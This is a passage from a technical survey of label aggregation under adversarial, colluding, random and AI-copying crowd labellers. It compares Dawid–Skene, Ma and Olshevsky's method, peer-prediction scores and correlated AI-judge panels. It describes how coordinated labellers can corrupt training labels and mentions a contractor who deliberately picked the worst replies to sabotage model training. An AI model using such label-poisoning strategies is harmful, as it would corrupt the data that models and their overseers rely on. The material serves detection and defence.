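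The break-even formula predicts that these adversaries need 43 per cent of the labels, which they supply when each labels 9 per cent of the items. The results fit this prediction well. When each adversary labelled 5 per cent of the items, almost every aggregation method got fewer than half the labels wrong. At 10 per cent, the adversaries dominated the results of every method except Ma and Olshevsky's own, which discards extreme values from the agreement matrix.

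In most of the simulations, each adversary labelled 40 per cent of the items. The adversaries were only a quarter of the workers but supplied 77 per cent of the labels, and only 38 per cent of all labels were correct. The other methods mostly got more than 60 per cent of the items wrong, while Ma and Olshevsky's usually got fewer than 20 per cent wrong. It was also the only method that still worked with as many as 28 adversaries, or 35 per cent of the workers, when the researchers varied the number from none to 40.

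Coordination among adversaries also affected accuracy. When the 20 adversaries answered independently instead of in groups, one of the other methods had an error rate below 20 per cent. Independent adversaries fit the Dawid–Skene model, so a method based on that model can learn to reverse their answers.

Ma and Olshevsky also added adversaries to 17 real datasets. This time all the adversaries gave the same answers, which were right on 10 per cent of items, and each labelled half of the items. As adversaries approached half of the workers, the error rate of almost every method approached 90 per cent, the adversaries' own rate. On the five large datasets, the other methods' errors rose rapidly, while Ma and Olshevsky's method stayed at about 10 per cent until adversaries made up around half of the workers. Without added adversaries, other methods did better on some of the datasets.

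The rapid rise is again due to the adversaries' workload. In the data on whether one sentence follows from another, the 164 real workers labelled an average of 49 items each and were right 84 per cent of the time. An adversary who labels half of the 800 items contributes as many labels as about eight real workers. By the formula, break-even comes when only about 9 per cent of the workers are adversaries.

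### Aggregated labels: learning about workers over time

Burke and Klein (2021), in *Confident in the Crowd*, simulated a project that collects labels one question at a time. The pool had 40 ordinary workers, who were right 60 per cent of the time on average, and five known experts, who were right 85 per cent of the time. The researchers added as many as 40 adversaries, who were right 15 per cent of the time. Harder questions pushed everyone's accuracy towards one half.

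They compared a majority vote, a weighted vote and three probabilistic methods. The probabilistic methods work as follows:

1. Ask a few of the available workers and calculate the probability of each answer from their estimated accuracies.
2. If neither answer has reached the required confidence, ask another worker and recalculate.
3. If the workers run out first, ask the experts, who cost five times as much.
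4. Compare each worker's answer with the final label and update that worker's estimated accuracy.

Maximum likelihood estimates a worker's accuracy as their past rate of agreement. The Bayesian version adds a prior, and a third version also gives less weight to low-confidence final labels.

Maximum likelihood and the confidence-weighted version kept their accuracy until about 35 per cent of the pool was adversarial. For the ordinary workers alone, the break-even share is only 22 per cent. The experts probably account for part of the difference, because their answers can settle doubtful questions and keep the estimates of the other workers' reliability from being reversed.

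The weighted vote did worst and fell below the plain majority vote when about 30 per cent of the workers were adversaries. It weights each worker by how often they agreed with past results. These weights can never be negative, so the method cannot reverse an adversary's answers. Once adversaries win some of the votes, their weights go up and the honest workers' weights go down, which makes the next votes easier for adversaries to win.

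The probabilistic methods' results varied much more from run to run as adversaries were added. Averaging accuracy over runs can hide this variation. For example, a method might treat the honest labellers as reliable in half of its runs and get 90 per cent of the labels right, then treat the adversaries as reliable in the other half and get 10 per cent right. Its average accuracy would be 50 per cent, but a real project gets only one run, so it would end up with either 90 or 10 per cent.

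### Aggregated labels: two kinds of colluder

In *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing*, Traganitis and Giannakis simulated 60 labellers and 5,000 items with three possible labels. Each labeller labelled about a fifth of the items. The colluders chose half of the items at random and all gave the same wrong answer for each. On the remaining items, one kind of colluder always gave the correct label, while the other made independent errors, as an honest labeller would.

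The table shows accuracy as the colluders' share of the crowd grew. Like Ma and Olshevsky's method, the gradient-descent method fits a rank-one pattern to the agreement matrix, but it has no protection against adversaries.

| Method | Colluders who are otherwise always right | Colluders who otherwise make independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Falls gradually | Falls, but beats Dawid–Skene beyond 20% |
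| Dawid–Skene | Falls quickly to 50% accuracy | Holds up to 20%, then becomes the least accurate |
| Gradient descent | Falls quickly to 50% accuracy | Beats Dawid–Skene beyond 20% |
| Ma and Olshevsky | Falls gradually | Beats Dawid–Skene beyond 20% |
| Traganitis and Giannakis, assuming an honest majority | The most robust up to a share of 50% | Stays high |
| Traganitis and Giannakis, with one trusted labeller | The most accurate at most shares | Stays high |

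A method that copies the first kind of colluder gets 50 per cent accuracy, because these colluders are wrong on half of the items. Dawid–Skene probably falls to that level because they agree with one another on every item, and the model treats perfect agreement as a sign of perfect accuracy. The second kind answer the other half of the items independently, so they sometimes disagree with one another on those items. This makes them look less reliable, which may explain why Dawid–Skene stays accurate at a larger share of these colluders.

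Traganitis and Giannakis next fixed the colluders' share at 30 per cent and varied the number of items the colluders targeted. Majority vote and Dawid–Skene became less accurate as that number grew. Against colluders who labelled all other items correctly, Ma and Olshevsky's method became more accurate again once more than about 60 per cent of the items were targets. Traganitis and Giannakis suggest that so many shared errors made the colluders easier to detect.

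The paper's detector misses colluders who err independently on most items and coordinate on only a few. It also misclassified some labellers when such colluders targeted half of the items and made up about 20 per cent of the crowd. The final labels were still accurate at that point, which shows that a project can recover good labels even when it misclassifies some labellers.

The tests on six real datasets gave similar results. When colluders targeted 90 per cent of the items, majority vote, Dawid–Skene and gradient descent lost accuracy with only a very small share of colluders. Ma and Olshevsky's method did better until colluders made up about 50 per cent of the labellers. The new method did better still in most cases, but on some datasets its accuracy dipped when only 10 per cent of the labellers were colluders. Traganitis and Giannakis think the clustering step may be the cause, because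 it works poorly when one group is much smaller than the other.

A trusted labeller made little difference while colluders were a minority. Once they exceeded 50 per cent, the version that assumes an honest majority picked the wrong group, while the version with one trusted labeller remained more accurate than every other method. These results suggest that crowd data can contain plenty of information even when more than half of the labels are wrong, and that one honest labeller may be enough to recover it. Wullschleger and colleagues, by contrast, remark that such data would be uninformative.

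### Aggregated labels: random labellers

Random labellers do less damage. Wullschleger and colleagues took a set of animal photographs that 20 people had labelled, choosing among 15 easily confused species, and replaced all the labels from up to half of these people with random ones. Every method coped with a few random labellers, and the advantage of the statistical models over majority vote grew as more were added. Dawid–Skene was more accurate than the models adapted from exam grading when there were few random labellers, but less accurate when there were many.

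The real labellers were right 66 per cent of the time on average, and a random answer is right one time in 15. So even when half of the crowd answers at random, about 36 per cent of the labels are correct. The random answers are spread over 15 species, so no wrong species gets many more labels than the correct one.

### Classifiers trained on adversarial labels

There is less evidence on trained classifiers. Subramanian and colleagues found that their classifier's AUC fell considerably only when a large proportion of the labellers consistently reversed the true label. This is what the calculation predicts. When nine labellers who are always wrong join three doctors, they supply three quarters of the labels, which is far beyond break-even. Nine labellers who answer at random supply just as many labels but cannot reverse the ranking.

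Subramanian and colleagues' model uses the identity of the labeller behind each label, so it could in principle reverse the inverters' answers. By the measure of Karger and colleagues, a crowd with 37.5 per cent perfect inverters and 62.5 per cent honest labellers who are right 80 per cent of the time has a quality of 0.60, compared with 0.36 for the honest labellers alone. If the project pools the same crowd's labels without recording who gave them, the labels are useless, because about half are right and half are wrong. The difficulty for a model that does track labellers is the mirror-image solution, which treats the inverters as honest.

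Dawson and Polikar (2021), in *Rethinking Noisy Label Models*, tested how much it helps a neural network to know who labelled each image. They used images of handwritten digits (MNIST) and of digits from photographs of house numbers (SVHN). Each image had only one label, so nobody could compare two labellers' answers to the same image. The labellers were also neural networks, and their best guesses were wrong about 8 or 9 per cent of the time. Honest labellers gave their best guess, while adversaries gave their second-best, which tends to be a plausible mistake.

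The proposed method has three stages:

1. Train a separate model of each labeller on the images that the labeller labelled, using everyone else's images without their labels.
2. Ask each model to label all the images, and combine the answers into one label per image.
3. Train the final classifier on these labels with an existing method for noisy data.

In one experiment, a single adversary supplied a growing share of the labels. On the handwritten digits, nine honest labellers supplied 9,000 labels in total and the adversary supplied up to 49,000, or 84 per cent of the final dataset. Three leading methods that ignored the source of each label failed as the adversary's share grew. The three-stage method remained accurate because the adversary had only one of the ten votes in the second stage, however many images it labelled.

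In the other experiment, every labeller supplied the same number of labels and the number of adversaries varied, up to nine of the ten labellers for the handwritten digits and four of the five for the house numbers. The three-stage method tolerated more adversaries than the other methods, but every method failed when there were enough adversaries. Giving each labeller one vote protects against a person who submits too many labels, but not against someone who opens many accounts.

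Random labels can harm a classifier even when the majority vote is almost always right. *Recovering Top-Two Answers and Confusion Probability in Multi-Choice Crowdsourcing* (2023) added random answers to CIFAR-10H, an image set with about 50 labels per picture, so that they made up 10 to 50 per cent of the total. At 50 per cent, the correct label still gets about half of the votes and each of the nine others only around 5 per cent. The researchers trained two neural networks, once on the full distribution of votes and once on only the two most popular labels for each image. At high shares of random answers, the networks trained on two labels were more accurate, because those trained on the full distribution had also learned to reproduce the random votes.

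### Removing suspects or keeping everyone

Ibrahim and colleagues say that excluding random labellers and adversaries is important for performance. Whether exclusion works better than a model that keeps everyone depends on how the bad labellers err. In the next table, each item has labels from five honest labellers, who are right 80 per cent of the time, and four bad ones. The weighted vote uses log-odds weights based on each labeller's true accuracy and treats all errors as independent. The figures are the percentage of items each approach labels correctly.

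| The four bad labellers | Keep everyone, one vote each | Remove all four | Keep everyone, weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong 80% of the time, independently | 61 | 94 | 98 |
| Toss a coin | 87 | 94 | 94 |
| Wrong 80% of the time, all giving the same answer | 46 | 94 | 87 |

Keeping every labeller is the most accurate approach against independent inverters, because the weighted vote reverses their answers and gains four useful labels. Keeping and removing the adversaries are equally accurate against coin-tossers. Removal is more accurate against colluders, because the weighted vote treats them as four independent labellers. Merging the colluders into one labeller, as Traganitis and Giannakis do, would match the accuracy of removal here.

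The table assumes that the project removes exactly the right people and knows everyone's accuracy. In practice, removal also discards some honest labels, which is easiest to see when there are no adversaries. *ANML* (2026) proposes a training method that keeps the 70 per cent of the data it rates most trustworthy. The next table gives its error rate on the Wine dataset as the share of low-quality or malicious data grows. Krum is an older defence that favours contributions close to most of the others.

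| Share of bad data | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use everything equally | 1.9% | 9.3% | 14.8% | 25.0% | 38.2% | 48.8% |
| Krum | 2.3% | 5.1% | 6.9% | 11.8% | 27.4% | 42.7% |
| Keep the best 70% | 2.9% | 2.4% | 2.2% | 3.8% | 12.1% | 26.8% |

Discarding 30 per cent of the data raised the error rate by one percentage point when all the data were clean, but lowered it by seven points when 10 per cent were bad. The method's errors grew quickly once the bad share passed 30 per cent. This is expected with a fixed cut-off, because even a perfect filter that keeps 70 per cent of the data must then keep some bad data. Bad data make up a seventh of what such a filter keeps when 40 per cent of the original data are bad, and two sevenths when 50 per cent are. A project that removes a fixed share of its labellers therefore needs a rough estimate of how many are bad.

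### Adversaries who know the right answers

The adversaries in all these tests are simulated, even where the honest labels come from real people. Most start from the true label and reverse it at a chosen rate. A real saboteur has to work out the true label first, and will sometimes get it wrong and give the right answer by mistake. Dawson and Polikar's adversaries also do this, because they work from their own guesses.

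Simulated adversaries who know every true label do more harm to a majority vote, but they are also more useful to any method that can reverse their answers. In Ma and Olshevsky's simulations, their method made almost no errors when the adversaries were always wrong, and got about 35 per cent of the labels wrong when the adversaries were right half the time. Its error rate stayed at 10 per cent on the large real datasets because the added adversaries were right on 10 per cent of the items, so reversing their answers gives labels that are 90 per cent correct. On one of these datasets, on document relevance, the real workers were wrong 32 per cent of the time on average. The method's low error rate there came largely from the added adversaries' knowledge of the truth, which real adversaries might not have.

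Real crowds can also pass the break-even point without any adversaries. Ma and Olshevsky's method was the best on all but one of the 17 datasets. In the exception, real workers rated how much surprise a news headline expressed on a scale from 0 to 100, and their average error rate was 51 per cent. The researchers counted every answer above 0 as a yes, so many of these errors may reflect different readings of a headline rather than careless or hostile work.

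## Labellers who share a source: copied answers and AI models with common errors

Labellers who paste answers from the same language model can share errors without planning to. Most of them probably want to save time rather than do harm. Their labels still resemble those of a colluding group because they get the same items right and wrong.

### How many labellers use AI

*People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reported that companies had fired several contractors who used AI while helping to train OpenAI's models. Contractors who check other people's work look for repeated words, typical AI punctuation and suspiciously fast answers. Internal rules forbid them to use AI-detection software, because it is unreliable. Cox also spoke to a contractor who sometimes chose the worst reply to sabotage training. The evidence comes from a few anonymous contractors,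 so it doesn't show how common any of this is.

Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, measured AI use in a short survey about drones and privacy in July and August 2025. They flagged people who both copied survey text and pasted in text from elsewhere, pasted at least once per written question, or admitted using AI. They flagged 8 per cent of 50 people on Prolific and 84 per cent of 49 people on Mechanical Turk. Everyone in both groups had an approval rate above 98 per cent for earlier work, so a good record did little to screen out AI users.

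Another study found much less AI use. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) describes an analysis in which chatbots appeared to have completed 16 per cent of Mechanical Turk responses. According to *AI Chatbot Integrity, AAPOR 2026 and AI Day for Federal Statistics* (2026), the figure for all 12 platforms was below 1 per cent of about 4,800 responses. The researchers work for Prolific, which has a commercial interest in the result. Xu and Malkin's figure is probably higher partly because they counted anyone who seemed to use AI for even one written answer. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had crowdsourced written text said they had seen AI-generated responses.

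These figures mostly concern written answers, and people who use AI for those may still click through multiple-choice questions themselves. Xu and Malkin found that 67 per cent of suspected AI users answered a simple multiple-choice question correctly, compared with 91 per cent of everyone else, although three leading chatbots all got it right. So a labelling project may get random labels as well as copied ones from people who use AI.

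An answer that is just a 1 or a 0 contains no clues such as punctuation, so the project has to look for copiers in the pattern of agreement between labellers.

### Why copiers can look better than honest people

Suppose half the true labels are 1 and honest labellers are each right 80 per cent of the time. Copiers all submit the answers of one language model, which is right 70 per cent of the time, and everyone's errors are otherwise independent. Two honest labellers then agree on 68 per cent of items, an honest labeller and a copier agree on 62 per cent, and two copiers agree on every item.

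If a fifth of the crowd are copiers, an honest person agrees with the others 67 per cent of the time on average, and a copier 70 per cent. Ranking people by agreement therefore puts the copiers on top, although they are less accurate. This happens whenever copiers make up more than about 14 per cent of the crowd, or 8 per cent if the model were right 75 per cent of the time. Dawid–Skene also overrates copiers, as it does with the five accounts that copy one person.

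### Correlated agreement

Peer prediction is a more careful way to count agreement. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) starts from a scheme called correlated agreement. A labeller receives a bonus of 1 for giving the same answer as a peer on the same item, and a penalty of 1 if their answer to that item matches the peer's answer to a different item. The score is the average bonus minus the average penalty.

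Dan answers 1 on all six photos, and Ana answers 1 on three of them. Dan agrees with Ana on half the photos, so his average bonus is 0.5. His answers also match Ana's answers to other photos half the time, so his average penalty is 0.5 and his score is 0. Ben agrees with Ana on five of the six photos, for a bonus of 0.83. Comparing his answer to each photo with Ana's answers to the other five gives 13 matches in 30 comparisons, so his penalty is 0.43 and his score is 0.40.

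The penalty matters most when one label is much more common than the others. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a set of messages in which 5 per cent are toxic. If honest labellers are right 80 per cent of the time, two of them agree on 68 per cent of messages, but a labeller who always answers "not toxic" agrees with an honest one on 77 per cent. After the penalty, an honest labeller scores 0.03 when compared with another honest labeller, and the one who always answers "not toxic" scores 0.

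Correlated agreement can also separate inverters from careful labellers, which the gain $G_k$ cannot do. Eve never agrees with Ana on the same photo but matches her on 60 per cent of comparisons between different photos, so Eve's score is −0.6. This result depends on comparing Eve with an honest labeller.

When a task has more than two possible labels, two answers count as agreeing if labellers give that pair more often on the same item than on different items. On a five-point scale for comparing two replies, "A is slightly better" and "A is clearly better" may therefore count as agreement.

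Copiers still score higher than honest people under this version. In the crowd with the 70 per cent accurate model, two copiers score 1.00 − 0.50 = 0.50 and two honest people score 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18. The penalty removes agreement that comes from habit, but copiers agree because they have the same information about each item.

### Comparing items with the same model answer

Zhang and colleagues remove the copied information by asking a language model to label the items, then measuring agreement only among items to which the model gave the same answer.

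A copier of the model has answered 1 on every item that the model labelled 1. Within this group of items, the copier is a constant labeller like Dan, so the bonus and the penalty cancel. Honest people still agree more often on the same item than on different ones, because some of these items are really 0s.

| Pair of labellers | Agreement on the same item | Correlated agreement | Conditioned on the model's answer |
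|---|---|---|---|
| Two honest people | 68% | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| An honest person and a copier | 62% | 0.12 | 0 |
| Two copiers | 100% | 0.50 | 0 |

The full procedure is as follows:

1. Ask the model to label all the items, or a sample of them, and group the items by its answer $k$.
2. Within each group, use everyone's labels to calculate how much more often answers $h$ and $l$ occur together on one item than they would by chance:

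$$\Delta_{h,l,k}=P(h,l\mid k)-P(h\mid k)\,P(l\mid k)$$

3. Treat $h$ and $l$ as agreeing in group $k$ if $\Delta_{h,l,k}$ is positive.
4. Take one labeller and one item that they labelled in group $k$. Pick a random peer who labelled the same item, and add 1 if their answers agree.
5. Pick another item in group $k$ that the peer labelled. Subtract 1 if the labeller's answer to the original item agrees with the peer's answer to this one.
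6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 over the labeller's items, average the results within each group, and combine the groups in proportion to how common each model answer is.

Low scores suggest copying, guessing or a fixed habit. If $X_i$ and $X_j$ are two people's labels and $Z$ is the model's answer, the score estimates how much the two people's labels have in common beyond what $Z$ explains:

$$I(X_i;X_j\mid Z)=\sum_k P(Z=k)\sum_{h,l}\big|\Delta_{h,l,k}\big|$$

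This is a form of mutual information, measured within each group of items. The expected score for two honest people is half of it, because the values of $\Delta$ sum to zero and the score counts only the positive ones.

### Strong and weak assumptions

In the table, every copier's answers matched the project's exactly. Real models can give different answers to the same question, so Zhang and colleagues examine the conditions that must hold for the method to work.

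Their strong assumptions require the project's copy of the model's answers to account for almost everything that copiers share. Once the project knows $Z$, it must learn almost nothing more about the truth from a copier's answer. If it also knows the truth, it must learn almost nothing about one copier's answer from another's. If both conditions hold, no strategy can beat honest labelling by more than a small margin, even if people mix their own judgement with the model's answers in complicated ways.

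The weak assumption requires only that, given $Z$, two honest people have more in common than two copiers, or a copier and an honest person. This is enough to protect against what Zhang and colleagues call naive strategies, where a labeller answers some items honestly and guesses or copies the rest.

For example, suppose the model has a usual answer to each item, which is right 70 per cent of the time, but gives the opposite answer one time in ten. Each copier and the project ask it separately. After conditioning, two copiers score 0.12, a copier and an honest person score 0.03, and two honest people score 0.16. The strong assumptions fail because the scores involving copiers aren't close to zero. The weak assumption holds because two honest people score highest.

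Zhang and colleagues also proved that the strong assumptions are needed against more elaborate strategies. In their counterexample, two people judge each item themselves, consult the model, and answer 0 only if both their own judgement and the model's answer are 0. With a leftover dependence of 0.1 between the copied answers, each scores a seventh more than they would by answering honestly. This strategy still requires people to judge every item, so it is an unlikely way to save effort.

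### Tests with simulated copiers

Zhang and colleagues tested the assumptions and the detector on two sets of human labels. In the first, five Mechanical Turk workers per comment judged whether 3,459 social media comments were hateful, offensive or toxic. The second had 10,461 pairs of AI-written replies, each pair compared on a five-point scale by two ordinary labellers and two experts. The copied answers came from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three small open models.

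The strong assumptions failed because copied answers usually remained related to one another and to human labels, even after conditioning on another answer from the same model. The weak assumption generally held when the project used the copiers' own model, but conditioning on a different model's answer often left much more of the copied information in place.

When everyone used the same model, copied answers had higher conditional information than human answers only for GPT-4 on the preference data, at 0.256 for two copied answers and 0.225 for two human answers. For GPT-3.5 on the toxicity labels, the human answers were higher by only 0.006.

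To test detection, the researchers replaced some of the real labellers with copiers, random labellers and biased labellers. The biased ones gave the most common label on 90 per cent of items and guessed on the rest. Each type made up between 0 and 20 per cent of the crowd. The table gives the average AUC for telling these simulated labellers from the real ones. The EM column shows the result of ranking labellers by their accuracy under Dawid–Skene.

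| Labels and copied model | Plain agreement | Correlated agreement | EM | Conditioned version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences, GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Preferences, GPT-3.5 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Preferences, Mistral | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Preferences, Gemma | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Preferences, Phi | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Toxicity, GPT-4 | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
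| Toxicity, GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Toxicity, Mistral | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Toxicity, Gemma | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Toxicity, Phi | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.83 |

The conditioned version had its largest advantage on preferences copied from GPT-4. In the worst tenth of those trials, the other methods' AUC fell to 0.45 or lower, which is worse than chance, while the conditioned version's reached up to 0.77. It did well even though this was the case where the weak assumption failed. Copiers made up at most a fifth of the crowd, so the method mostly compared each copier with honest people, with whom the copier had less in common.

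With the other four models, EM equalled or beat the conditioned version on preferences. Those models' answers probably differed enough from people's that EM estimated low accuracy for the copiers. The conditioned version is therefore most useful when the copied model's answers are good enough to be mistaken for a careful labeller's.

In all but one of the cases tested, the conditioned version beat ordinary correlated agreement even when the project had model answers for only half of the items. If the project doesn't know which model labellers are copying, it can calculate a score for each likely model and keep the lowest. This worked when copiers chose at random between two models and the project had answers from both.

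The researchers counted all the original labellers as honest, although some may have been guessing or copying. The models are also several generations old. A more accurate model leaves less agreement between honest people after conditioning. In the worked example, if the model were right 95 per cent of the time instead of 70, the score of two honest people would fall from 0.15 to 0.03, and the project would need many more items to tell them from copiers. Zhang and colleagues warn that if models become much better than people, the method could reward mistakes that people share.

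They also tried a version for written answers on reviews of 500 conference papers. GPT-4 turned each review into 19 numbers for praise or criticism of features such as novelty and clarity. The researchers then removed the part of each review's numbers that pointed in the same direction as those of an AI-written review of the same paper, and compared what was left with other people's reviews. This detected fake reviewers better than comparing the full reviews did, but the proofs don't cover this version.

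### How many votes a panel of AI models is worth

Zhang and colleagues expect copying to be less of a problem when each copier uses a different model, because the copied answers are then less alike. Projects that replace human labellers with a panel of AI models rely on the same idea. But measurements published in 2026 show that models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* compares nine models from seven families with the majority answer of 100 people on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. If $k$ is the number of models and $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between two models' errors, the panel is worth about

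$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

independent votes. The average correlation was 0.391, which gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. If further models were equally correlated, even an unlimited number of them would be worth only 1/0.391, or about 2.6 votes. Two other sets of questions gave 2.35 and 2.48 votes. The corresponding figures for human labellers were between 4.0 and 5.8.

The panel's majority vote was right on 72 per cent of the questions, compared with the 94 per cent predicted if the models' errors were independent. The best single model scored 71.8 per cent. Unanimous votes were right 91 per cent of the time, compared with an expected 99.99 per cent. Dawid–Skene and a vote weighted by accuracy recovered at most 11 per cent of the lost accuracy, even with access to the correct answers.

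Some of these shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. A third of the questions came from those people disagreed on most, and the study counts any answer that differs from the majority's as an error. But grouping the questions by how much people disagreed explained only 7 per cent of the accuracy gap. The panel included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the exact figures may not hold for newer models.

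### Discounting shared votes

A project can reduce the damage by giving related models less weight. *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (Berti-Equille, 2026) adds this weighting to a Dawid–Skene model with one accuracy per labeller. Each model in a group of $m$ related ones gets the weight $1/m$, so the whole group counts as about one vote. For the five accounts that all copy one person, this corrects the odds from 1,024 to 1 to 4 to 1. Unlike temperature scaling, it leaves the evidence from independent labellers unchanged.

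The project can group labellers by the base model they run on, or by how often they give the same answer. Berti-Equille also tried grouping labellers that seemed to make the same mistakes, but this failed when related labellers were in the majority. The method treated their answers as correct, so they appeared to make no mistakes.

The tests used 13 AI agents built on five small base models. Some agents differed only in their prompts or in whether they could look things up. Discounting raised accuracy from majority vote's 62.4 per cent to 71.6 per cent on 160 multiple-choice exam questions, and from 67.4 to 70.7 per cent on 10,000 questions.

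This panel's composition favoured the method. The largest group had six agents that were right less than half the time, while a group of four was right about 80 per cent of the time. Across 2,852 smaller panels drawn from the same agents, discounting helped when the largest group was weaker than the rest and hurt when it was the strongest. Berti-Equille found no way to tell these cases apart without known answers. With 20 known answers, choosing the best agent was more accurate than every aggregation method on three of the four question sets.

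Other methods try to model the shared errors directly. The Ising models of Balasubramanian and colleagues do this for yes-or-no labels. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* also cites CARE, a method that models correlations between AI judges and reduced aggregation errors by up to 25 per cent.

Many new methods still assume independence. *AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) estimates how well each AI judge's ratings track an item's hidden quality and weights the judges accordingly. It treats ratings as points on an ordered scale, so it needs fewer parameters than a full confusion matrix and works with a few hundred items. On three benchmarks, its scores correlated more strongly with human ratings than those of any other aggregation method tested. But it assumes that judges' ratings are independent once the item's quality is fixed.

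### When honesty lowers a labeller's weight

Aggregation methods can also give labellers a reason to change their answers. Suppose a careful labeller spots a partly hidden pedestrian and expects the other four labellers to miss it. If they do, EM will probably take 0 as the true label and count the careful labeller's 1 as an error, so answering 0 would have protected the careful labeller's estimated accuracy. If many of the others copy a language model, its answer is also a good guess at the majority answer, so copying it both saves effort and raises a labeller's weight.

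Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, proved that weighting workers by EM estimates can reward untruthful reports. In their model, each worker reports the probability that one of two AI replies is correct, and wants as much influence as possible over many rounds. The proof covers versions of EM whose estimate of the truth follows the majority. Workers can then increase their weight by siding with the majority, and the platform may never learn to follow the most accurate worker. Its extra error, compared with following that worker from the start, grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

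Even checking reports against the truth doesn't guarantee honesty if the rule for weighting workers is poor. Hao and Duan give an example in which a worker gets a weight of 1 for a report within 0.2 of the outcome (0 or 1), 0.5 for one within 0.5, and 0 otherwise. A worker who thinks the probability of a 1 is 0.6 can expect a weight of 0.3 by saying so and 0.6 by reporting 0.8.

Their own method reduces each worker's weight in proportion to the squared difference between the report and the outcome. The worker who believes the probability is 0.6 expects a squared error of 0.24 from reporting 0.6 and 0.28 from reporting 0.8, and so expects to lose less weight by reporting honestly. With this rule, the platform's extra error grows only with the square root of the number of rounds. But the platform must eventually learn the truth, as a navigation app can when road sensors report the traffic.

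## Honest disagreement mistaken for bad labelling

Methods that judge labellers against their peers treat disagreement as evidence of poor work. They can therefore give less weight to a labeller who correctly spots a half-hidden pedestrian that most others missed. Many tasks also have no single correct answer. Two careful people can disagree about whether a joke is offensive, for example, without either making a mistake. On these tasks, such methods penalise people with uncommon views.

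*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) calls such differences human label variation. It reserves "annotation error" for labels people give for invalid reasons, such as sloppiness or a misread instruction. It also cites an analysis of two datasets in which people rated or compared AI replies. Over 30 per cent of the examples contained disagreement, and error alone explained fewer than a quarter of those cases.

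### A minority that looks worse than a constant labeller

Suppose a large crowd labels 100 comments as offensive (1) or not (0). Four-fifths of the crowd find ten comments offensive. The other fifth find those ten and 30 others offensive, perhaps because the 30 mock a group these labellers belong to. All of them read carefully and report their own views accurately. One extra labeller reads nothing and always answers 0.

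| Labeller | Average agreement with the crowd | Unpredictability score per comment | Gain over base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority view | 94% | 0 | 0.33 |
| Minority view | 76% | 0.57 | 0.10 |
| Always answers 0 | 84% | 0 | 0 |

Majority and minority labellers agree on 70 of the 100 comments, so a minority labeller's average agreement is 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 100, or 76 per cent. The constant labeller's average is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 60, or 84 per cent, because they agree with the majority on 90 comments and with the minority on 60.

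The unpredictability score penalises minority labellers even more. A model that assumes one true label per comment will treat the majority view as the truth. It then learns that minority labellers answer 1 on a third of the comments it treats as 0, but it can't predict which third. They score 0.57 nats, not far below a coin-tosser's 0.69, while the constant labeller scores 0 because its answers are perfectly predictable.

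Subtracting the base rate correctly ranks the constant labeller last, but it doesn't show that the minority labelled honestly. Someone who shared the majority view and tossed a coin on 30 of the 100 comments would also have a gain of about 0.10. We can't use the score to tell that person from one who read every comment carefully and disagreed.

Some projects filter workers by agreement even in tasks where people hold strong opinions. *Brexit Means Brexit* describes the labels from workers it screened out of a political labelling task as "random or contrary". Inspection had shown that several prolific workers were not reading the texts. Agreement among the approved workers later reached 0.74, but a project that admits only workers who agree with the others will get high agreement whether or not it has removed the careless ones.

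### What filters remove from real crowds

In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Eve Fleisig, Matthias Orlikowski, Philipp Cimiano and Dan Klein tested filters on real and simulated spammers. To study real ones, they needed datasets that keep every label, including those from people the organisers had rejected. They considered 22 datasets and could use two. Most of the others had no record of who the spammers were. For four, somebody had identified unreliable labellers but the data were no longer available, and in three the organisers had removed only one person.

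The first usable set, DICES-350, comes from *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023). In it, 123 people judged the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations, and the organisers flagged 19 of these people for low-quality work. The other set, from *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (Huang, Fleisig and Klein, 2023), contains 207 Mechanical Turk workers' answers, on a seven-point scale, to 16 questions about their working lives. Forty of these workers were flagged as spammers.

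Fleisig and colleagues compared random removal with three filters, which remove the people with the lowest reliability scores. For MACE, the score is the estimated probability that a person answers in earnest. Another filter uses Cohen's kappa, which corrects the agreement between two people for chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items they agree on, and $p_e$ is the share they would agree on by chance, given how often each of them uses each label. A person's score is their average kappa with everyone else.

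CrowdTruth, the remaining filter, tries to allow for ambiguous items. Leaving out scaling factors, the quality $Q_i$ of labeller $i$ is

$$Q_i=\Big(\sum_{j,u}\mathrm{sim}(i,j,u)\,Q_j\,U_u\Big)\Big(\sum_u \mathrm{sim}(i,u)\,U_u\Big)$$

The first bracket measures labeller $i$'s agreement with every other labeller $j$ on item $u$, giving more weight to good labellers. For single-label tasks, $\mathrm{sim}(i,j,u)$ is 1 if the two labels match and 0 otherwise. The second bracket measures agreement with everyone else's combined answer. If seven others said "safe", two "unsafe" and one "unsure", an answer of "safe" has a similarity of 0.95 and "unsafe" has 0.27. The factor $U_u$ is small for items that divide the crowd, so disagreement on those items lowers a labeller's score less. These quantities depend on one another, so the algorithm recalculates them until they stop changing much.

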